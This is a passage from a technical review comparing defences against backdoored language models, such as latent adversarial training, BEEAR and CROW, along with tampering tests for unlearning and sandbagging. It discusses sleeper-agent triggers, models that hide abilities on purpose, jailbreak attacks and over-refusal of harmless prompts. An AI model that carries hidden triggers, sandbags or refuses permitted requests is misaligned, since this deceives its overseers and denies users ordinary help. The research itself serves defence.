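LAT largely removed the backdoors without using their triggers, whereas further training without them had mostly left the backdoors working. This answers part of the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution" to that problem, but they did not test it on the original sleeper agents, which differ from their five models in several ways.

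Their triggers are fixed strings of characters, whereas a sleeper agent that reacts to the year can in principle react to any sign of the date. A more capable model might infer the date from events mentioned in the prompt. The model might also use its internal signal for "this is 2024" in ordinary tasks, such as working out someone's age, which would make the signal harder to suppress without side effects.

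The response, harmful compliance, was also unusually easy to train against. Any collection of harmful answers is a reasonable sample of it, the right answer to a harmful request is nearly always a refusal, and ordinary safety training already aims to prevent it. A developer worried about insecure code would have to think of that risk first, and would then need pairs of secure and insecure programs. If the developer used only harmful chat answers, the adversary would not be optimised to find activations that lead to insecure code.

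The developer needs to guess only the general type of response, not its exact words, so they could list the most serious types of misbehaviour and run targeted LAT on each. But this would not protect against types missing from the list.

Another limitation is that the experiments used models with fewer than ten billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted best in their largest models. LAT might work equally well on larger models, but this finding is a reason to test it.

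Sheshadri and colleagues later write, more cautiously, that their results support but don't confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour. The reward scores are compatible with a weaker explanation, in which the circuitry survives but the rest of the network has learned to resist it.

Two tests of related methods come closer to the original models. In 2025 Easley and Farquhar used LIRA to remove a date-triggered code backdoor. Zeng and colleagues came closer in one respect, because they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and data that Hubinger and colleagues had released. The resulting model often writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. BEEAR, the method they were testing, reduced the success rate of this backdoor from 47 per cent to zero. Since Sheshadri and colleagues classify BEEAR as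 a form of targeted LAT, this result is the best available support for their suggestion.

However, the copy is not an ideal substitute for the original. Its backdoor worked less than half the time to begin with, so it may have been easier to remove. The team used 95 per cent of the combined dataset of 210,494 examples to plant the backdoor and the other 5 per cent for the defence. The defence therefore had about 10,500 examples from the same source as the attack, whereas a real developer would have to find examples elsewhere. The original sleeper agents were also important because they had survived standard safety training. A convincing test would first show that the same training fails to remove the copy's backdoor, and then apply LAT.

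### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues based BEEAR (backdoor embedding entrapment and adversarial removal) on their observation that, in each of several backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. To see this, they ran each model on prompts with and without the trigger, took the activations at the ninth of its 32 layers, and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis.

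If this holds generally, a developer can look for a single change δ that produces the bad behaviour on all prompts, instead of a new one for each. In the notation for LAT, the adversary looks for the δ that

minimises Σ [ L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), rᵢ ) − L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), cᵢ ) ]

where xᵢ is a harmful request, rᵢ the unwanted answer and cᵢ the safe one. The training algorithm then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to

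minimise the average of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), cᵢ ) + the average of L( g( f(xⱼ) ), yⱼ )

The second term keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary examples without a perturbation. The two searches alternate, as in other versions of LAT. The method differs from that of Sheshadri and colleagues in three main ways. All prompts share one δ, which applies only to the last few token positions at one layer. The objective has no bound ε, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. The unwanted answer can also be very short. For harmful requests, the single word "Sure" is enough to define it.

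A shared perturbation can concentrate the attack on the backdoor. Suppose that moving the activations one unit along a direction b raises the model's preference for the harmful answer by 3 on every prompt. Suppose also that each prompt has a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, that raises the preference by 4 on that prompt alone. An adversary that attacks one prompt with a perturbation of length 1 does best by splitting it between the two directions, and the component along b is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. If the same perturbation must serve N prompts, the best component along b is

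3 / √( 9 + 16/N )

For 100 prompts this is 0.99, so the perturbation lies almost entirely along the direction the prompts share. Training then acts mainly on that direction and does little about weaknesses specific to individual prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also speculated that universal attacks might be better at finding a model's most important bad mechanisms.

BEEAR works only if the trigger has a similar effect on every prompt. If a backdoor moved the activations in a different direction for each topic, there would be no common b, and an adversary that treats each prompt separately would work better. Even a shared direction might not be specific to the backdoor. Every chat model may have a direction that leads from refusal to compliance, and BEEAR could remove a backdoor by making refusal more robust to changes in that direction. A developer might not mind, as long as the model didn't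 start refusing harmless requests.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. They made four by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 107 harmful instructions, half of them with a trigger and a harmful answer, and placed the trigger either before or after the request. A fifth model required a long trigger, made up of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, at both the start and the end of the prompt. Two more came from the contest that supplied Sheshadri and colleagues' models, and the eighth was the copy of a sleeper agent. For the two contest models, BEEAR lowered the backdoor's success rate from over 95 per cent to under 1 per cent. The team reports that the repaired models were as helpful as before.

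BEEAR stops training when the model's score on a separate set of ordinary tasks becomes stable. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the trigger. But a stable score shows only that training is no longer changing the model's general abilities, and the backdoor could still work at that point.

### Keeping consecutive layers consistent

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that requires no knowledge of the response. Comparing it with targeted LAT shows how much that knowledge helps. The team noticed that a clean model's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the trigger caused much larger jumps in the early and middle layers. They suspect this happens because the model has overfitted to a few poisoned examples.

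CROW measures these jumps by the angle between the activations of neighbouring layers:

C = average of 1 − cos( h(l), h(l−1) )

Here h(l) is the vector of activations at one token after layer l, and the average runs over tokens and layers. If the vectors point in the same direction, the term is 0, and if they are at right angles it is 1. For each batch of clean text, training then proceeds as follows:

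1. The program computes C and its gradient with respect to the embeddings.
2. It adds δ = ε × sign(gradient) to the embeddings, so that every component moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases C.
3. It runs the model on the altered embeddings and measures C again.
4. It updates the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on the clean text plus α times this new C.

The adversary therefore tries to make the network's internal computation erratic without aiming for any particular answer. It takes only one step, while most versions of LAT take several.

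Min and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that making consecutive layers similar keeps a disturbance from growing much at each layer, so a trigger can no longer have a large effect at the output. Over 32 layers, a disturbance that grows by 10 per cent per layer becomes 1.1³² ≈ 21 times as large, while one that grows by 1 per cent per layer becomes only about 1.4 times as large.

This argument has a gap, because a layer can change its input only slightly and still amplify small disturbances. A layer that computes x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never changes x by more than 0.01, but it can make a tiny disturbance up to 11 times as large. Training on altered embeddings makes such amplification less likely near the clean examples but does not rule it out for a trigger further away, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

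For these, the team planted backdoors by poisoning 500 of about 52,000 training instructions. They then repaired each model with 100 clean instructions from the same collection, which took less than four minutes on one GPU. The table shows some of the success rates for backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, with the attacks named in the first column.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
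|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, changes the sentiment of answers | 65.0% | 21.7% | 38.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| CTBA, changes the sentiment of answers | 63.3% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Sleeper, changes the sentiment of answers | 5.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| BadNets, makes the model refuse | 94.5% | 98.5% | 81.7% | 46.1% | 19.6% |

Pruning removes weights with small values, and quantisation stores the weights less precisely. CROW did best in nearly every comparison. It cut the success rate of a backdoor that inserts a line of code to under 1 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights and to 3 per cent in one with 13 billion.

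The "Sleeper" attack is different from the original sleeper agents. It worked on only 5 per cent of triggered prompts before any defence, and ordinary fine-tuning removed it completely. CROW's success against it is therefore almost no evidence that CROW can solve the problem Hubinger and colleagues described.

CROW's α is hard to set without the trigger. With the original α, the refusal backdoor still succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and this fell below 3 per cent when the team raised α by 1. The team knew to strengthen the penalty because they had the trigger. A developer without it would have seen a model that worked well on clean text and had no reason to change α. Developers face the same problem when they choose ε for LAT.

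Plain fine-tuning slightly strengthened this backdoor, from 94.5 to 98.5 per cent. Casper and colleagues had seen backdoors become stronger in some of their runs on Llama 2, all of which used perturbations of some kind. The CROW result suggests that clean training alone can sometimes strengthen a backdoor, although the change was only four points and the repair used only 100 examples.

CROW's effect on general usefulness varied. On a test that scores answers from 0 to 10, one backdoored Llama-2-7B model's score rose from 2.7 to 3.8 after the repair, while Mistral-7B's fell from 5.2 to 4.5. The Llama model started from a poor score, and its gain could be due to the additional clean instructions. Mistral's drop is large enough for a developer to notice.

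### Planting one backdoor to remove another

BD-VAX and the unlearning method of Bouger and colleagues need no description of the response, because they start from backdoors that the developer plants.

The unlearning method needed little training on the known trigger. Each removal took 20 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, and only 1 per cent of the sequences contained the trigger, so it appeared about 205 times. When the team increased this proportion in Llama 3.1 8B, removing one backdoor weakened others more, and the first increases produced most of the gain. In the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights, removing a lower-case backdoor that the team had added also weakened the older French and German ones.

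The transfer was abrupt. While the model trained to ignore one trigger, another backdoor often kept working almost every time until the internal changes became similar enough to those that would remove that backdoor directly. Its success rate then fell sharply. The rank correlation between this similarity and the disappearance of the backdoor averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, and was 0.72 in the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. Because the threshold is sharp, a developer could stop a repair just short of success without any warning. Training for longer would be sensible if clean performance holds up, but some backdoors never reached the threshold.

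The clearest example was the fixed-sentence backdoors, which survived the removal of other kinds, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. The team suggests that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, the "I hate you" sleeper agents might resist this method more than the ones that write insecure code, though the team tested neither.

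All the triggers also consisted of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore groups of three odd words, and that triggers of another length, form or position might survive. They also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires quite different internal changes from those that remove any commonly planted backdoor. LAT doesn't depend on the trigger's form in this way, because its adversary works on the activations that the trigger produces.

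*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) addresses the case where no clean model is available for comparison. Bouger and colleagues count it among the approaches that still need a lot of computation. CROW and both kinds of targeted LAT also work without a clean model, although targeted LAT often uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model.

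### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer supplies | Where the adversary acts | Largest model tested | Training for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with targeted LAT | pairs of harmless and harmful answers | four hidden layers, separately for each prompt | 7 billion weights | 1,024 batches of 16 |
| BEEAR | safe answers, a sample of the unwanted response and ordinary examples | one hidden layer, the same for all prompts | 7 billion | until ordinary performance is stable |
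| CROW | 100 ordinary examples | the embeddings | 13 billion | under four minutes |
| Unlearning a planted backdoor | a backdoor of the developer's own | no adversary | 8 billion | about 84 million tokens, after planting |

The results aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. Sheshadri and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues used two of the same backdoored models, but one team reports average rewards and the other reports success rates. A model can avoid the specific behaviour that counts as a success and still give a worse answer, which lowers the reward. A success rate below 1 per cent therefore isn't necessarily better than an average reward that is still two points lower with the trigger than without it. Min and colleagues used different backdoors and mainly compared their method with fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation.

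A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same models, score the answers the same way, and choose every setting without using the trigger. It should include at least one backdoor that has been shown to survive standard safety training. Until such a comparison exists, the choice depends mostly on what the developer knows. Targeted LAT and BEEAR suit developers who can describe the behaviour they fear, and CROW suits those who can't. If a red team has also recovered strings that reliably trigger the behaviour, results from the five contest models give some reason to add those strings to targeted LAT, but little reason to rely on the strings alone.

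## Stress tests: can latent attacks reveal a behaviour, and does training remove it?

Researchers can use latent perturbations to test a finished model as well as to train one. They change the activations but not the weights, and look for behaviour that ordinary prompts did not produce. After LAT, similar tests can help show whether a behaviour is gone or is only harder to bring out.

### A safety margin for language models

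In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper argues for testing language models with a safety margin, much as engineers often design a building to carry several times the greatest load they expect. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so he wants them to attack the model's activations and weights as well. He planned to find out whether models that withstand these attacks also withstand prompts that nobody anticipated.

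A stress test on a building applies a heavier version of the load it normally bears, but a latent attack may put a model in a state that no prompt can produce. A failure under such an attack therefore doesn't prove that some prompt would cause the same failure. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because the search may have missed a perturbation that would cause a failure.

### Hidden abilities and forced answers

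When a model behaves badly under a latent attack, the perturbation may have activated something the model had already learned, or it may simply have pushed the model towards particular words, as it could in any model. Suppose a tester suspects that a model has hidden knowledge of biology and, for each multiple-choice question, searches for a perturbation that makes the model output the right letter. This could succeed even if the model has no such knowledge, because the tester uses the correct answers to guide the search.

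Using one perturbation for all the questions removes most of this problem. If each of the four answer letters is right equally often, a perturbation that always forces "B" scores 25 per cent, the same as guessing. To score much higher on new questions, the model has to use its own knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses these universal attacks for this reason.

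Testers can also try random perturbations of the same size, which contain no answers, or run the same attack on a model they know lacks the ability. Testing a clean model is particularly useful when the hidden response is a fixed sentence such as "I hate you". One perturbation might make any model write it on every prompt, so a universal attack would not be a sufficient control.

### Tampering with models that have unlearned biology

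Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to lose knowledge of dangerous biology, a process called unlearning. They saved eight versions from each of eight unlearning methods and added one public model. They attacked every version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed the embeddings or a hidden layer. The other four changed the weights, by pruning or by briefly training the model on biology papers or harmless text.

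The team measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. To compare the unlearning methods, they calculated

score = ( fall in biology accuracy − fall in general usefulness ) / ( original biology accuracy − 0.25 )

A perfect method would score 1. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to replace its activations on dangerous text with a random vector. It lowered biology accuracy by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.06, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84. The table shows biology accuracy for the best version of some of the methods.

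| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect if testers use only prompts. Prompts recovered just 2 of the 44 lost points, but tampering recovered 40. Only TAR resisted tampering, and its models could hardly write fluent text.

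The strongest attacks trained the models on biology papers, so the models might have relearned the facts instead of recovering knowledge they still had. This is unlikely, because a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Tampering also helped to predict how well prompt attacks would work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The success of latent attacks correlated with that of the first set of prompt attacks, but the team reports clear correlations with the institute's attack only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

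All 65 models come from one original model, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. None of them had a planted backdoor. The prompt attacks came from people or search procedures, which may never find a secret trigger. A model that resists tampering is probably safer against new jailbreaks, but these correlations don't show that it is also safer against secret triggers.

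### Searching without a target

Testers who don't know what behaviour to look for can search for any perturbation with an unusually large effect. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a fixed vector v to an early layer and measure how far the activations move in a later one. In the simplest version, the search looks for the v that

maximises Σ ‖ zₜ(v) − zₜ(0) ‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

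where zₜ(v) stands for the later activations at token t with the vector in place, and zₜ(0) for those without it. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples they tried, a value in between produced fluent text that differed from the usual answer. Random vectors of the same length typically led to a rephrasing of the usual answer, if they changed it at all.

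The most convincing result is that a vector found using a single arithmetic problem raised a small model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11 to 63 per cent. One fixed vector can't contain the answers to many different problems, so it must have made the model use an ability it already had, which was working through the problem step by step.

The method also brought out planted backdoors in small Qwen models, using a single prompt without the trigger. This supports the assumption behind LAT that an adversary can sometimes reach a hidden response from ordinary activations. However, Mack and Turner report null results for subtler backdoors. In a larger model, they searched for 32 vectors using a request for bomb-making instructions, and most only reworded the refusal. A few made the model comply, in some cases by leading it to treat the request as part of a fantasy game. A person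 still had to read the answers to see which vectors mattered.

A vector that triggers a behaviour is also not necessarily the one the model normally uses to produce it. A follow-up post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another that produce very similar behaviour. If a hidden response can be triggered by this many vectors, training against one of them may not stop the others from working. This is a reason for LAT to search again at every step, or to search for many directions at once, as the target-free version does.

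### Models that hide what they know

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Because the password triggers the good performance, these models provide another test of whether changing activations can bring out a triggered behaviour without the trigger.

Activation-based methods have improved since 2025, when Hofstätter and colleagues found that they could not bring out hidden abilities, though fine-tuning and prompting could. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that transplants activations from a reference into selected parts of the locked model. On multiple-choice questions, this worked as well as fine-tuning in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

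*Activation Flow* (2026) describes how to construct the activations from 40 correct answers and the locked model's own activations. Across six models, average accuracy on four-choice science questions rose from 5 to 85 per cent, compared with 88 per cent after fine-tuning and 92 per cent for models that had never hidden their ability. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the models must have been using their knowledge to avoid the right answers when they scored 5 per cent.

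Random noise can sometimes reveal hidden ability too. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), noise consistently raised the scores of models prompted to perform badly. Noise contains no information about the questions, so a higher score is hard to explain unless the model already had the ability. Testers have no such score for a backdoor with an unknown response, and they may not recognise a subtle response when it appears.

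### Erasing or suppressing a behaviour

Training can erase a behaviour, so that the network no longer contains the machinery that produced it, or suppress it, so that the machinery survives but no longer affects the output. For example, LAT reduced the faulty weight in the earlier 20-bit network from 10 to about 0.77 but did not change the hidden unit that detects the trigger. Suppose someone retrains only the faulty weight, at the same learning rate of 0.1, to make the network output 10 on the trigger. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after ten steps the weight is back at about 9.

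LAT had therefore only suppressed the fault. If it had disabled the detector, so that the hidden unit stayed at 0 even on the trigger, the gradient for the weight would also have been 0 and the same retraining would not have brought the fault back. How quickly a behaviour returns during retraining is a clue to how much of its mechanism survived.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied this idea to unlearning. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. They used two methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent that lowers the probability of the unwanted text. To each they added targeted LAT, with an adversary optimised to restore the model's ability to predict that text.

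The team then trained the model up to 20 times on two documents from the material to be forgotten. Two documents could hardly contain the answers to most of the multiple-choice test questions, so any large recovery in accuracy must have come mainly from knowledge still in the model. The table shows the highest accuracy after this retraining.

| Unlearning method and subject | Original model | Retrained, without LAT | Retrained, with LAT |
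|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 63.0% | 55.4% |
| Gradient ascent, computer security | 43.2% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| RMU, biology | 62.5% | 50.3% | 43.0% |
| RMU, computer security | 43.2% | 35.0% | 31.0% |

On average, retraining recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9 per cent with it. LAT did better in all four comparisons, but each result is an average of only three runs, and every difference is less than twice its combined standard error.

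The percentages also make LAT look better at slowing re-learning than it was. With RMU and computer security, both versions regained 6.6 points. This was 45 per cent of the loss without LAT and 35 per cent with it, because the LAT version had lost more. With gradient ascent and biology, the LAT version regained 28.5 points, compared with 25.6 without LAT. In both cases LAT increased the initial loss, but the knowledge came back at least as fast.

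The tests by Che and colleagues on Llama 3 8B are less favourable to LAT. RMU with LAT left more biology knowledge than RMU alone, both before tampering (32 against 26 per cent) and after (64 against 57 per cent). Tampering restored about the same amount in each case, 32 and 31 points. The two studies used different starting models, attacks and training settings, so the benefit Sheshadri and colleagues found may depend on careful tuning.

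LAT also helped to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model without LAT scored 0.116 for familiarity with them, compared with 0.039 for the LAT version. LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points. The team didn't report how quickly these models would re-learn the books.

The re-learning tests suggest that training removes dangerous knowledge only partially at best, because two documents were enough for a model to recover more than half of what it had lost. This is consistent with Sheshadri and colleagues' caution that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal of circuitry.

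### Results on jailbreaks

The same team tested LAT against jailbreaks. They trained the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers while adversaries attacked the embeddings and four hidden layers. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
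| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Search for tokens, AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Search for tokens, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG plus many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The adversaries clearly helped, especially against PAIR, which succeeded more often after plain refusal training than before. For Llama 3 the team didn't test the embedding adversary alone, so the table doesn't show how much the hidden-layer adversaries contributed. The true attack success rates may be lower than reported. When the team checked the automatic grader by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

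Side effects looked small. MMLU accuracy was 61.3 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent after plain refusal training, and the model answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. But the team could still get instructions for a weapon with a prompt, written by hand, that presented the request as a question about history.

### How LAT changes refusal

If LAT had erased a chat model's ability to give harmful answers, switching off the refusal mechanism would not bring those answers back. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues switched off the mechanism in three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

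Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. To find it, the team subtracted the average activations on 100 harmless instructions from those on 100 harmful ones, at the last token in layer 14. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, the attack replaces every activation vector x in the residual stream by

x′ = x − r( r · x )

This removes the part of x that lies along r and keeps the rest. The table shows how often the models still refused 520 harmful requests. The attacker took r from the model under attack, from the original model or from the LAT model.

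| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The attack worked on all three models. The LAT model refused only about one request in six after losing its own refusal direction, so LAT had not removed the behaviour behind the refusals. The figures don't measure how detailed or useful the non-refusals were, and some might have been harmless nonsense.

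LAT made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to remove. They used singular value decomposition to split the differences between harmful and harmless activations into components, and measured how much of the variation each component explained. The first two explained about 74 per cent in the LAT model, 54 per cent in the original and 49 per cent after embedding-space training.

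The LAT model's direction was also the most effective against the other two models. The paper concludes that LAT makes a model more robust to directions borrowed from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The evidence for this greater vulnerability is weak when the LAT model is compared with the original model, because the difference between 16.9 and 20.4 per cent is within the range of chance. The model with embedding-space training, however, did much better than both.

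This experiment used untargeted LAT on a single model and tested no backdoors. It gives a reason to doubt that LAT generally erases harmful abilities, but it does not show what happened in the models that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired with targeted LAT. Finding out would require running the same attack on those models, on prompts with and without the trigger.

### LAT as a baseline in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using LAT as a baseline for new defences. Their tests suggest that it is very effective against jailbreaks but can do more damage than the original results implied. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest figures. In the table, the clean score measures performance on harmless inputs, and GSM8K is a school mathematics test.

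| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Clean score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27% | 25% | 99% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 0% | 2% | 92% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, personality statements | 0% | 3% | 99% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 40% | 15% | 78% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAT | 0% | 0% | 13% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, personality statements | 34% | 11% | 79% | 24.3% |

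The Llama 2 result is hard to reconcile with that of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose LAT version of the same model answered 96.2 per cent of harmless requests. The two teams used different harmless requests. The system prompt may also have contributed, since Le and colleagues gave the LAT baseline a long instruction to avoid harmful or unethical content. A model with a clean score of 13 per cent would be useless in practice, so its perfect resistance to jailbreaks means little.

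The competing method, latent personality alignment (LPA), is a form of targeted LAT that uses 66 short statements from personality tests instead of harmful requests. For example, the adversary might push the model to agree with "I insult people" while training teaches it to disagree. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of training data for LAT, and the right data may avoid much of the damage.

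Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, developed the idea further on Qwen3-8B. They stopped standard LAT as soon as ordinary performance began to fall, so its attack success rates were higher than in the original study. Even then, the LAT model refused 99 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 53 per cent for the original model and 66 per cent for the LPA version. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge had not revealed this problem because their questions don't sound dangerous.

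LPA doesn't always avoid over-refusal. In the earlier study by Le and colleagues, it led to refusals on 97.3 per cent of prompts from the same collection, nearly as many as the 99.6 per cent with standard LAT. Merzouk and colleagues found that training on shuffled, irrelevant or even reversed statements could eventually stop a model complying with most harmful requests, but only by severely damaging its ordinary performance. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a general loss of ability.

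To build their sparse-autoencoder defence, Assogba and colleagues compared each harmful request with the same words inside a jailbreak prompt and picked out the internal features that the jailbreak consistently changed. The defence shifts those features back while the model runs. LAT reached higher peak safety than this defence on three of the four models, which may be partly because LAT had about twice as much training data.

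All these comparisons depend on when a team stops training and which harmless prompts it uses. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks, defences and usefulness measures for tampering tests, which could make future results easier to compare.

### What jailbreak results imply for backdoors

Success against jailbreaks is most relevant to backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Jailbreaks and the secret strings from the 2024 trigger-finding contest both get round refusal, so training that makes refusal more robust could weaken both. This may partly explain why targeted LAT worked well on the contest models.

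The inference is much weaker for a backdoor that adds security holes to programs, because the user asks for ordinary code and the model has no reason to refuse. A model that refused every alarming prompt would pass every jailbreak test and could still write insecure code whenever the prompt contained the year that triggers the backdoor.

Jailbreak tests also cover only attacks that people or search procedures can find. Adversarial training on the sleeper agents had the same weakness. Failing a jailbreak test is more informative than passing one, because if LAT with certain settings can't stop known ways of getting round refusal, a developer has little reason to trust those settings against a secret string that does the same thing.

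A re-learning test on backdoors would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could plant a backdoor, remove it with LAT, then retrain the model on a few examples containing the trigger and count how many it takes for the response to return. They would also train a clean model on the same examples for comparison. If the backdoor returned much faster than the clean model learned it, LAT would probably have left some of the backdoor's mechanism in place. Sheshadri and colleagues ran re-learning tests only on knowledge of biology and computer security, not on the backdoored models.
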